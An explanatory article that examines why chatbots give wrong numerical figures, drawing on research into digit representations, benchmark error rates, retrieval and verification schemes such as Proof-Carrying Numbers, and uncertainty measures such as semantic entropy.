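In this example the model has learned the town's approximate size and is guessing the last three digits. The "48" is fairly reliable, and "about 48,000" would have conveyed it without the guess. If the "48" is right, 48,317 is off by at most 2.1%.

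Each token also depends on the ones before it. If the software randomly selects a wrong first token, such as "47", the model then adds a likely ending for a number that starts with 47, and might produce 47,902. In ordinary generation it does not go back to change the "47", and the finished number looks as natural as a correct one.

A correct figure can have a low joint probability, since a model may divide its probability between "48,317", "48317" and other ways of writing the same number. A wrong figure can also have a high one. In the example with 900 old pages, the outdated £8.86 would have a probability of about 0.9. Outdated values can therefore have higher probabilities than guessed digits, although the two look the same in print.

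### Digits held separately

Levy and Geva found that when language models get a number wrong, they tend to get a single digit wrong, which can put the answer far from the correct value. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and a model that gets the sum wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, which are closer. People who half remember a number tend to know its approximate size, so an error of exactly 200 seems less natural to them than an error of one or two.

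To test this, they had Llama 3 8B work out 5,000 sums of seven numbers each, all with totals under 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, which was often not the last. They also asked the model which was larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the difference was in the units, 97% when it was in the tens and 92% when it was in the hundreds. If the model compared numbers by size, pairs that differ by hundreds should have been much easier than pairs that differ by a few units.

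Levy and Geva then looked for the digits inside the model. As a model processes text, it turns each token into a long list of numbers called its internal representation. The researchers trained probes, simple mathematical functions meant to recover a particular piece of information from that list. Each probe places the ten digits around a circle, like the hours on a clock, so that 9 is next to 0. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers and tested them on another 200.

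The probes recovered every digit of a number correctly 91% of the time for Llama 3 8B and 92% for Mistral 7B. Attempts to read the number as a single value succeeded less than 1% of the time, and probes for digits in most bases other than 10 rarely exceeded 20%. The two models gave similar results even though Llama handles 375 as one token and Mistral handles it as three, so separate tokens alone cannot explain the separate digits in Llama's representation.

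A probe can detect information that the model does not use, so Levy and Geva also changed the representations. They gave Llama 3 8B problems such as "375 + 0 =" and shifted one digit by five places around the circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in around half. A random number would have matched 0.1% of the time. The representations of separate digits therefore affect what the model writes, but Levy and Geva acknowledge that, given the modest success rate, the model may also represent the same number in other ways.

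They suggest that storing each digit separately has an advantage. If a model stored 120 as a single quantity, an internal disturbance of 1% could turn it into 121, but the same disturbance would leave separately stored digits unchanged. Storing digits separately may also help explain why wrong figures look so definite. As a number stored this way becomes less reliable, it stays exactly the same until a digit changes, and then it becomes a different exact number.

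These experiments all tested arithmetic, not recall of figures such as populations or prices. They mostly used two small models, although GPT-4o made similar errors when adding 20 numbers. If recalled figures behave the same way, errors may not be confined to the last few digits. In the invented example, a wrong final token causes an error of at most 2.1%, but a wrong first digit could turn 48,317 into 68,317.

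### A preference for low digits

A model that has to guess a digit does not guess evenly. In many collections of real figures, such as populations and financial accounts, more numbers begin with 1 than with any other digit. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d as

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

which comes to 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, asked whether language models pick up this imbalance from their training data. They counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a public collection of 22.4 terabytes of training text, and found that the frequencies closely followed Benford's law.

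They then needed a test in which favoring low digits would be a mistake. Their benchmark has more than 1,000 examples of each of seven kinds of problem, including multiplication, division, simple equations and finding the next number in a sequence. They chose the problems so that the digits 0 to 9 appear equally often in the correct answers. A model with no preference should therefore use each digit about 10% of the time.

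The six open models in the test, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, consistently used low digits too often. In Mistral 7B's answers, the digit 1 often made up more than 12% of digits, while 8 and 9 appeared much less often than they should have. This bias was fairly small across all answers but stronger where the model had gone wrong. Shao and colleagues recorded the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer, and these digits closely followed Benford's law. The preference for low digits therefore seems to matter most when the model has little else to determine the digit.

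In a simpler test, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of numbers and asked it to double the last one. When the list ended in 1.81, 8.26, the model took 1.81 as the last number. When another list ended in 8.51, 1.05, it correctly picked 1.05. Across many lists, it was noticeably more accurate when the digit it had to produce was 1 or 2 than when it was 8 or 9.

Shao and colleagues traced the preference to a small group of units in the models' later layers, and report that disabling these units reduced the preference and corrected some of the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the units contribute to the errors. The evidence that the units got their preference from the training text is weaker, because it rests on how closely the distribution of digits in the answers matches that in the training data, and a match does not prove that one caused the other. Proving that the training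 text is the cause would require training a model on text with evenly distributed digits.

The benchmark tests calculation, so applying it to recalled figures is again an inference. If the last three digits of 48,317 were a guess, a preference for low digits would make some endings slightly more likely but no more accurate. It would also make the guess harder to notice, because real figures contain many low digits too.

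### Whether figures fail more often than other facts

Given these mechanisms, numbers might be the weakest part of a chatbot's answer. Two recent datasets allow a comparison with other kinds of fact, and their results look very different.

*FactNet* (Shen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database behind much of Wikipedia, into short questions, such as when a certain person was born. The facts covered three groups of languages and four types, with 500 facts of each type. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered the questions from memory. On the English facts, it got 34.2% of questions about dates and periods wrong, and 31.7% of those about relations between people or organisations. It made fewer errors on quantities such as measurements (16.5%) and on places (12.8%). The model declined to answer fewer than 3% of the questions.

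Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, used real conversations instead. They selected 400 from a public collection of chats from April to August 2023, each with two questions and two answers, and people marked all 800 answers by hand. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers. The rate was 60% both in conversations about mathematics and numbers and in those about dates, times and calendars, the two highest of 24 topics.

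| | Shen and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Written from Wikidata facts | Asked by real users in 2023 |
| Sample | 2,000 facts in three language groups | 800 answers on 24 topics |
| Models behind the rates below | GPT-4o | 25 models, mostly small |
| Dates | 34.2% wrong | 60% |
| Quantities or numbers | 16.5% wrong | 60% |
| Overall | 22.4% wrong (English) | 31.4% |

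Dates are difficult in every dataset, but the results for other numbers differ. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of "number" question used. In the real conversations, typical words in the number topic include "solve", "equation", "square root" and "probability". People were asking the chatbots to calculate, while GPT-4o had to recall a measurement. A high error rate on sums in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot recalls figures such as the height of a mountain.

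The models were also very different. Vicuna-13b produced 183 of the 400 conversations. It is a small open model from 2023, much weaker than anything a major company now offers. GPT-4, the strongest well-known model of the time, produced five. Neither dataset covers the chatbots of late 2026, but the GPT-4o results are closer to them.

The 60% is also not very precise. Ren and colleagues do not report how many answers each topic contains. With 800 answers across 24 topics, the average is about 33, which would give a margin of error of around 17 percentage points either way. The marking is also somewhat uncertain, because three people marked the first half of the conversations with only moderate agreement, and one person marked the second half alone. Ren and colleagues count answers that do not address the question as hallucinations, so only 157 of the 251 hallucinations contradicted known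 facts.

The overall rate of 31.4% is also a poor baseline, because it includes jokes and greetings, where the rate was zero. Topics with more factual content had rates such as 36.4% for medicine, 33.3% for science, 32.1% for geography and 28.1% for finance. Numbers and dates still did worse than these topics, but by a smaller margin. Finance was below the overall rate even though it is full of figures.

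The FactNet results are more useful for recalled figures, though they too have gaps. Shen and colleagues do not say how many facts of each type were in English. If they divided the English facts evenly, there were about 167 of each type, which would make the margin of error about 7 points for dates and 6 for quantities. The difference between dates and quantities is too large to be chance, but the difference between dates and relations could be.

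Dates and quantities both count as figures here. Their average error rate is about 25%, compared with 22% for relations and places, which is not a clear difference with samples of this size. On this evidence, whether an answer contains a number is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, and the kind of number matters much more.

That does not make every quantity safer than every date. The quantities that FactNet lists elsewhere are elevation, area and height, which hardly ever change. A benefit rate or a train fare is also a quantity, but it has all the difficulties of a changing fact. The dates in the test may have been harder for a reason unrelated to digits. Wikidata can list birthdays for people about whom little text exists, and as Kalai and colleagues point out, there is no pattern to help a model with an exact birthday it has not learned.

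The results by language fit this explanation. GPT-4o's error rate rose from 22.4% for English to 35.7% for the middle group of languages and 44.1% for those with the least material. Over the same range, the error rate of Qwen-2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 27.8% to 48.3%. Shen and colleagues say the questions were built from English labels. If that was true for all three groups, part of the increase comes from how little the training data contain about the subjects, not from the language of the question.

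Shen and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by type of error. In 34% of them, the model had confused two related people or things, which often had similar names. In 28%, it had given the wrong date for the right subject, such as the date of death instead of the date of birth. Another 24% had the wrong value but the correct unit, and the remaining 14% had no obvious source. Many of the wrong dates were therefore real dates that belonged to something else, like 1901 in the example of Marie Curie's Nobel Prize.

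## Figures that are looked up or calculated

When a chatbot searches the web or reads an uploaded document, the model can copy a figure from the text instead of recalling it. If a retrieved page gives the weekly asylum rate as £9.95, "9.95" usually becomes the most probable continuation, even if £8.86 was far more common in the training data. To calculate a figure, the model can write a short program. Separate software then runs the program and adds the result to the text.

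Grounding a model means having it base its answer on a retrieved document or database. This helps most with rare and recent figures, which a model is least likely to recall. But it also adds steps that can go wrong. The software has to find the right page, and the model has to pick the right line, copy the digits and put the right numbers into any sum. The model's memory can also interfere. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model received a text with an altered drug dosage and sometimes "corrected" it to a different value. The same tendency could lead a model to replace a new dosage with the one it learned in training.

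### The right digits from the wrong page

A chatbot can accurately copy a figure from an outdated page. When a writer for Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?* asked ChatGPT how much of her savings the Financial Services Compensation Scheme would protect if her bank failed, it answered £85,000, the old limit. It gave the correct limit, explained what had changed and linked to the scheme's website only after she told it to reveal its source. Which? blames such errors on the websites ChatGPT uses. Asking for the source worked in this one case, but a chatbot could just as well link to the outdated page.

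A search may also return an old page and a new one together. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on company filings, treats ignoring conflicting values as a separate type of error. The reader sees one figure and no sign that the sources disagreed.

Errors about the year can be harder to notice, because organisations name their years differently. Japanese companies usually call the twelve months to March 2025 fiscal 2024, while Indian companies usually call them fiscal 2025. *FinRetrieval* (Kim and Huang, 2026) tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools over several steps, on 500 questions about single company figures. With access to a financial database, Claude was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on American companies than on others. Kim and Huang attribute the difference to mismatched fiscal periods. Among companies whose year ends in December, Claude was more accurate on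 the non-American ones.

A figure can also be wrong because it applies to a different place. Like Full Fact, Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* reports that chatbots commonly overlooked regional differences in the rules, especially on legal questions. For example, most working-age adults in England pay a fixed charge for each prescription item, while prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. If a chatbot gives the English charge to a reader in Cardiff, the answer is wrong even if the chatbot copied the figure correctly from an accurate, current page.

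### Three ways to get one balance wrong

A figure drawn from old government accounts can be wrong because of a wrong definition, a copying error or a correct calculation on the wrong inputs. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 70 questions about 1,435 scanned volumes of United States Treasury accounts. The researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulated Dropbox drive that holds the scans. Each agent had to find the right volume, read the pages it needed and answer with one exact number.

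Answering one question required finding the combined balance in the unemployment trust fund accounts of the States and Territories on 30 June 1945, excluding the account for railroad workers. The answer is in the "Subtotal" row of a table on page 668 of a 766-page file. One digit of the answer is an 8 so faint that it looks like a 6.

| Answer | How an agent could reach it | Error |
|---|---|---|
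| $6,679,298,407.45 | Reads the Subtotal row correctly | None |
| $6,679,296,407.45 | Reads the faint 8 as a 6 | $2,000 too low |
| $7,315,691,196.62 | Takes the "Total" row, which includes the railroad account | 9.5% too high |
| $6,209,588,494.49 | Subtracts withdrawals from deposits, but leaves out the fund's earnings | 7.0% too low |

The Total row gives a balance under a different definition. The last answer in the table is a correct subtraction that omits about $470 million of earnings. Gemini's 12,210 for small-boat arrivals was a similar error, a correct subtraction from the wrong starting total. Tambi and colleagues list the Total row figure and the last answer as plausible mistakes, whether or not any agent made them. The misread digit was a common mistake. The ten agents made three attempts each, and 16 of the 30 attempts gave the answer with the 6, while 11 were right.

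An error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion hardly matters to most readers, though the same slip at the start of the number would. The agents could have settled the faint digit by using other figures in the table, since receipts minus withdrawals give the same balance:

9,010,689,947.62 − 2,331,391,540.17 = 6,679,298,407.45

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 64.8% of its attempts across all 70 questions, the most of any model, and GPT-5.6 Terra solved the fewest, at 16.7%. Most failures produced a wrong number rather than no number, and the most common cause was a misread digit. Poor scans made this worse. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 73% on the clearest scans but only 25% on the 20 questions with the blurriest scans, where Opus still solved 60%.

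For someone who has just received a figure, how often the agent's figures are right matters more than the share of questions it solves. Gemini 4 Argon came second with 60.0% of questions solved, because it ran out of time without answering in more than a quarter of its attempts. When it did give a number, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 69% for Opus, so a reader would have had more reason to trust its numbers. Repeating the question would have been a poor check on either agent, because in 72 of the 700 combinations of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number all three times.

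### How often figures from documents are wrong

The Treasury questions are deliberately hard, so their failure rates do not apply to ordinary documents. In an older study closer to everyday use, *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization*, Cao, Raman and colleagues (2024) had language models summarise the section of a company's annual report in which managers discuss its results. These sections average about 17,000 words and nearly 500 numbers. For each model, one of the researchers traced every number in the summaries of 20 reports.

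The share of wrong numbers was 6.48% for Claude 2.0, 3.97% for Claude 2.1 and 5.74% for GPT-4. Cao and colleagues sorted the errors into four types.

| Type of error | Meaning | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | A real number attached to the wrong thing | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% |
| Rounding error | A number rounded incorrectly | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% |
| Arithmetic error | A wrong calculation from numbers in the report | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% |
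| Fabricated number | A number with no source in the report | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% |

In one arithmetic error, a summary put a company's unsecured term loans at $600 million, although the report listed loans of $300 million and $250 million, a total of $550 million. A fabricated number appeared in a sentence comparing net income of $39 million in 2018 with $33 million the year before. The report contained no such comparison, but the sentence reads like any other line in a financial summary.

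These rates are rough. Judging from the percentages, GPT-4's 5.74% appears to represent seven wrong numbers out of 122, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 11%. The four types of error add up to only 4.9% for both Claude 2.0 and GPT-4, so the published breakdown does not account for all of the errors.

The largest category, context mismatches, may also include accurate summaries. Cao and colleagues give the example of a summary stating that marketplace subscriptions made up 89% of a company's revenue in 2018. The report gives 89% for both 2018 and 2017, so on an ordinary reading the summary is true but leaves out a year. If other cases in the category are like this one, the real error rate was lower than 4% to 6%.

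Newer measurements indicate that a figure copied from one table cell deserves more trust than one combined from several. *FAITH* (2025) builds its questions from real annual reports, so the correct value is always known. It found that Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading models of mid-2025, were accurate overall but still got 10% to 20% of multi-step figures wrong. *FinVerBench* (2026) describes the same results much more starkly, as a fall from 95.6% accuracy on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with many variables. The two descriptions may refer to different models or levels of difficulty, and the first comes from the people who ran the test.

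A model that makes few errors when it summarizes a document can still make many when it answers questions about it, because in a summary the model chooses which numbers to include. Cao and colleagues found that it mostly took them from the text, although more than half the numbers in the reports appeared only in tables. A person with a question needs a particular figure, wherever it is. The 4% to 6% is therefore a poor guide to how often a chatbot will answer correctly when someone asks for a figure from a table.

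### What Saturn's 57% counts

In September 2026 several outlets reported that chatbots get most financial questions wrong. The reports were based on Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026), which tested 18 models on 121 questions about money in the United Kingdom, including pensions, tax, debt and savings. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Saturn asked each question five times and left one retired model out of the averages. The other 17 passed 43% of the time on average. The pass rate was 12% on hard questions, which combined several tax rules and required precise figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) adds that some models failed 99% of the hard questions.

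An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so one omission was enough to fail it. This standard lowers the pass rate quickly as the list of requirements grows. Suppose an answer needs ten items, and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, independently of the others. It would pass

0.92¹⁰ ≈ 43%

of the time, the same as Saturn's average, although 92% of the items were correct. (The ten items are invented, and real questions will have differed in how many they needed.)

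The failures themselves were often omissions. According to Randall, 18.4% of them left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% were incomplete in some other way. Together these make up 55.5% of the failures, or about 32% of all answers. If every failure had a single cause, at most 25% of all answers failed for something other than being incomplete:

0.57 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.25

That 25% includes faulty reasoning and invented rules as well as wrong figures. Fabricated rules accounted for 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of answers) and outdated guidance for 2.3% (about 1.3% of answers). Saturn judged 57% of answers inadequate, but the share of individual figures that were wrong must be a good deal lower.

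An answer that gives the correct pension allowance but omits the deadline for using it may cost someone as much as an answer that gives the wrong allowance. Saturn also found that the models passed only 54% of the easiest questions, which required no calculation, so better arithmetic alone would not have fixed the problem. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, had the highest pass rate, at 61%. Free models failed 63% of the time, compared with 49% for paid ones.

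Saturn sells AI software to more than 750 financial advice firms, which compete with free chatbots for the same customers. It therefore has a commercial reason to show that consumer chatbots are inadequate, and the strict standard it chose made a dramatic headline more likely. This objection applies less to the ranking of the models, because Saturn held them all to the same standard.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

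Using ordinary software for calculations should remove errors like the $600 million in loans, because a program adds correctly every time. *FinVerBench* cites a proposal to stop using language models for any arithmetic and have them work from a fixed list of facts. But a program adds only the numbers the model gives it, so if the model leaves out a loan, the program will produce an exact total of the others.

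Every agent in the Treasury test could run Python programs, so the results give some idea of how much difficulty remains when calculation is easy. Averaged over the ten agents, the success rate was 38% on questions that needed only a lookup, 33% on those that needed arithmetic, 49% on percentages and 41% on statistics such as averages. The questions that involved calculation were not clearly harder than the lookups. Small differences between the groups mean little, because only 12 questions were pure lookups and a percentage can still be correct when a digit near the end of a number is misread. Still, the results fit the finding that most of the difficulty was in reading the inputs.

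A program can also check inputs. To prepare the correct answer for the 1945 balance, Tambi and colleagues wrote one that calculated the balance in three ways: from receipts and withdrawals, from the total minus the railroad account, and from the 51 individual balances. It accepted the answer only if all three agreed. A misread 6 in the Subtotal row would have failed this test. Chatbots could run such checks whenever a table contains its own totals, but many figures, such as a benefit rate on a web page, have nothing to be checked against.

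### Fetching a figure from a database

A database can prevent some reading errors because it stores each value with a label, date and unit. Google applied this idea to public statistics in 2024 with DataGemma, a pair of open models linked to Data Commons, its collection of official data. One model wrote a database query beside each statistic it generated, so that the software could put the stored value next to the model's own. A clear difference between the two values is a reason to check the figure. The other model fetched tables from the database before it answered.

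Kim and Huang measured how much a financial database helps by having each model answer the 500 questions twice, once with web search alone and once with the database as well. The table gives the results with extended reasoning switched on.

| Model | Web search only | Web search and database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.8% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.8% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.2% | 90.6% |

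Claude's 19.8% makes web search look worse than it is, because Claude's search tool returned only short extracts, while the other two chatbots' tools could open whole pages. Claude also had a "gave up" rate of 55%, which covers cases where it found relevant information but timed out or declined to answer. Gemini's rate was under 1%, so almost all of its failures must have been wrong figures. That makes its 31% failure rate more of a problem for readers than it first appears, because a reader who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

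The comparison also favours the database. Kim and Huang work for Daloopa, which owns it, and they took both the questions and the correct answers from it. The database was therefore certain to contain every figure the test asked for, which is not the case with everyday questions. Even with the right value available, the best systems missed about one figure in ten.

### One figure through Proof-Carrying Numbers

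A model can fetch the right value and still write a different one. Solatorio, who works on data at the World Bank, proposes checking the model's answer just before the reader sees it. His example is economic growth in the Philippines in 2024, which the World Bank gives as 5.7%.

The software first retrieves a record, called a claim, from the database. The claim has an identifier and contains the indicator (GDP growth), country (the Philippines), year (2024), value (5.7) and unit (per cent), along with details such as the dataset version. The model then writes its answer. Wherever it uses a number from the database, it adds a hidden tag with the claim's identifier and the number to display.

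Before anything appears on screen, a small program called the verifier looks up the identifier, converts the number to the record's unit and compares the two values. The developer or the data provider chooses the rule for this comparison in advance. It may require the exact value, or allow rounding, different ways of writing the same quantity (such as "5K" for 5,000), or a small difference if the text includes a word like "about". If the comparison succeeds, the reader sees the number with a badge and can open the details of the record. If it fails, the number appears with a warning. A number without a tag appears with no mark.

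| Number in the answer | Tagged? | Rule | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Yes | Exact value | Verified |
| 6% | Yes | Exact value | Warning |
| 6% | Yes | Rounding to a whole number | Verified |
| about 5.8% | Yes | Within 0.1 points, with "about" | Verified |
| 5.7% | No | Any | No mark |
| 6.4% | Yes | Rounding to a whole number | Verified |

Solatorio's rounding rule can verify the 6.4% even though the correct figure is 5.7%. The verifier rounds both numbers before comparing them, and both round to 6, so a figure that is wrong by 0.7 points gets a badge. A developer could close this gap by also requiring that the displayed number have no more digits than the rule allows. Even with that fix, the "6%" that Solatorio himself gives as an example of a hallucinated growth rate counts as verified if the rule permits whole numbers.

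Where its rules apply, the method is stricter than asking a second model to check the first. *FinGround* (2026) tested an automatic checker on 50 wrong values that were within 5% of the truth, and it caught only 71.4% of them. Adding numerical limits raised this to 89% but also produced more false alarms. Tambi and colleagues used a language model to mark answers. It was given the correct answers but still passed 32 wrong ones, most of them off by a single digit. A program that checks for an exact match will always find the difference between 6,679,296,407.45 and 6,679,298,407.45.

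The model also cannot add the verification mark itself. Only the verifier can add it, so the display ignores any tick or the word "verified" that the model writes in its answer. Solatorio proves this and several related properties mathematically. The proofs concern the software, and it would take an experiment with readers to establish whether the marks help people.

### What a match proves

A verified mark proves only that the displayed number matches a value in the database under the chosen rule, not that the value is current. If a database still contained the £8.86 asylum rate, the software would mark £8.86 as verified. The record's details would help only if they included a date and the reader opened them.

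The mark also doesn't prove that the figure answers the question, because the verifier compares only the numbers, not the words around them. If the model wrote that *inflation* in the Philippines was 5.7% and attached the record for growth, the comparison would succeed and the mark would appear. Cao and colleagues warn of the same kind of error, giving the example of a summary that turns a $75 million profit into a $75 million debt. Their results suggest that such errors are not rare, since real numbers in the wrong context were the most common error in the summaries. The mark could make these errors more convincing when it appears beside them.

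The source may also be wrong. In seven of the 70 Treasury questions, the printed figure did not match the totals in its own table, so even an exact copy of it would be an error. Agencies also revise official statistics, and a database can hold both an early estimate and a later one.

Many correct figures will have no mark. The model may omit a tag, and Solatorio acknowledges that poor tagging would leave many numbers unmarked. Calculated figures may also go unmarked because no record holds their value. For example, a chatbot may correctly work out a yearly total from a weekly rate, but the database may not contain that total. An unmarked figure may therefore be correct, though it is worth checking first. Marked figures may still be out of date or irrelevant.

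### A link beside the figure

Chatbots already offer a simpler signal, a link to the page that supposedly supports a statement. An ordinary link doesn't guarantee that the figure is on the page, though readers may take the link as proof. The model or the software around it chooses the link, and Solatorio notes that a model sometimes cites the right dataset but gives the wrong number from it.

The page may also be a poor source. Which? found that ChatGPT answered a question about council tax reductions with a link to a Reddit discussion, and that Google's AI Overviews cited an Instagram video on how many Individual Savings Accounts a person can pay into. Google objected that the findings seemed to rest on 15 queries. That is too few to estimate an error rate, but enough to show that a link can lead to an unreliable page.

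An unopened link helps a reader judge a figure only if right figures have links more often than wrong ones do. If the chatbot adds links to 15 of the 17 right figures in the earlier answer and two of the three wrong ones, 88% of the linked figures are right, compared with 85% of all figures. A reader who trusted every linked figure would be only slightly better off than one who trusted every figure, and would still accept two of the three errors.

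Large audits are little help in replacing these invented numbers with real ones. The BBC study, for example, counted faulty answers rather than individual figures and their links. To learn whether a link is a sign that a figure is right, researchers would need to count how often the cited page contains the chatbot's number, separately for right and wrong numbers.

Links are more valuable to readers who follow them, because they make checking quicker. In the earlier example, a three-minute check was worthwhile only if an error would cost more than 20 minutes. If a good link reduces the check to 30 seconds, the threshold falls to

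0.5 / 0.15 ≈ 3.3 minutes

and many more figures become worth checking. A reader who opens the page can also see its date, which may reveal an outdated rate, and the heading above the number, which may reveal the wrong region or definition.

Searching the page for the exact digits is less reliable. The number may be missing because the model rounded it or correctly calculated it from others. In the summaries by Claude 2.0, about 86% of the numbers that did not appear in the report came from such simple operations. The number may also be present but wrong. If a chatbot gave the 1945 balance with the misread 6 and linked to page 668, a reader who opened the link would find the right table and row, with a faint digit that looks like a 6.

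## Whether a model can tell its correct figures from its wrong ones

Many figures in chatbot answers have no database record or source page to check against. Software can still look for signs that the model was uncertain, using token probabilities, repeated answers to the same question, the model's internal representations, or the confidence the chatbot reports when asked. Each method gives an answer a score. Researchers mostly use AUROC to measure how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

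### Token probability

The simplest score is the probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer (*Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 2025). It takes almost no extra computation, because the model has to calculate these probabilities anyway. In the earlier example, the town population of 48,317 scored 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014.

Researchers often score a complete answer by averaging the logarithms of its token probabilities, which prevents long answers from scoring badly just because they are long. But an average can hide a doubtful figure. Suppose 48,317 appears in a sentence of 12 tokens, and every token except "48" and "317" had a probability of 0.99. The average is then equivalent to

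(0.7 × 0.02 × 0.99¹⁰)^(1/12) ≈ 0.69

per token. That looks fairly confident, although the figure had only about one chance in 70. A useful score has to cover the digits alone, and sometimes only a few of them. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that in "born in 2002" the only wrong token may be the final "02".

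*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested the averaged score on three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. (A confabulation is a fluent but ungrounded answer.) The score's AUROC was 0.77 to 0.81 on trivia questions, but only 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Models assign a high probability to misconceptions that many web pages repeat.

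*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, concludes that methods based on token probabilities tend to flag too much but miss errors that a model makes with high certainty.

### Agreement across repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measurement. Their software asks a question ten times, with random selection of tokens, and groups the answers that mean the same thing. It then calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups:

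semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability of group c, and the sum runs over all groups. The main version calculates p(c) from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of the ten answers that fall into the group, so it needs only the text of the answers. It performed about as well.

Suppose the question is when people first landed on the Moon, and all ten answers say 1969. There is one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Now suppose the question is a town's population, and the ten answers are 41,000, 43,200, 44,600, 46,000, 47,100, 48,300, 48,317, 50,000, 52,400 and 56,000. If each answer forms its own group, every p(c) is 0.1 and the entropy is

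−10 × 0.1 × ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30

which is the highest value that ten answers can produce.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models and five sets of questions. Its average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer. They also adapted it to longer text by splitting biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 claims. For each claim, the software generated questions it would answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and compared the results. This procedure could test each figure in a long answer, but it requires many extra requests to the model.

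Ten answers give only a rough estimate of a model's uncertainty. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of these methods, reports that common approximations of semantic entropy are too low. With ten answers, the estimate can't exceed 2.30, even if the model has spread its probability over hundreds of possible endings. More answers may not improve ranking much, though. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) varied the number from 5 to 25 and found that AUROC stayed about the same.

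Temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens, made more difference in that study. A lower temperature produces less varied answers. On trivia questions, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for a Qwen model from 0.76 to 0.83, and tuning the temperature on sample questions raised the AUROC to 0.85.

### When two numbers count as the same answer

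Semantic entropy depends on how the software groups the answers, and numbers are hard to group because they can be close without being equal. With exact matching, ten different answers between 48,010 and 48,490 have the same entropy as ten between 41,000 and 56,000, although the first set varies by only about 1%. Rounding the answers before comparing them separates the two cases.

| Two answers match if they are equal | Ten different answers from 48,010 to 48,490 | The ten answers from 41,000 to 56,000 |
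|---|---|---|
| Exactly | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| To the nearest 1,000 | 0 | 2.16 |
| To the nearest 10,000 | 0 | 0.90 |

Rounding creates arbitrary boundaries, since 48,499 and 48,501 round to different thousands. The right tolerance also depends on the question. Rounding to the nearest ten is harmless for a population, but it would turn the year 1969 into 1970. For a weekly payment, even a few pence matter.

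Farquhar and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other, which causes errors with dates. They asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered 1998 in some responses and 1 October 1998 in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the software treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain.

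Automatic grouping is imperfect for ordinary text too. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared a language model's groupings with a person's and found scores of 0.71 to 0.86 on measures where 1 is a perfect match.

Experiments need a similar rule to decide whether a figure is correct. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, instructed their AI grader to require agreement to the last significant figure. If the correct answer is 120k, 115k and 124k pass but 113k fails, and "around 100k" counts as no answer. The same instructions accept 1.75 for a height of 1.73 metres, which breaks the rule. Published detection rates for figures therefore depend partly on such grading choices.

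*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) measures how similar answers are instead of sorting them into strict groups. For numbers, software could measure similarity by the distance between them, or just report the spread. Eight of the ten population answers lie between 43,200 and 52,400, which would support "roughly 48,000" but not 48,317.

### Classifiers trained on internal activations

Levy and Geva used probes to read a number's digits from a model's internal representations, or activations. Researchers can train a similar classifier to estimate whether an answer is right. They collect many answers, mark each one right or wrong, and train the classifier to predict the marks from the activations. It can then score new answers while the model is writing them, without extra requests to the model.

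In an early study, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues found signs of error in activations, concentrated in particular tokens, such as those that contain the exact answer. They also found cases where the activations encoded the correct answer but the model wrote a wrong one.

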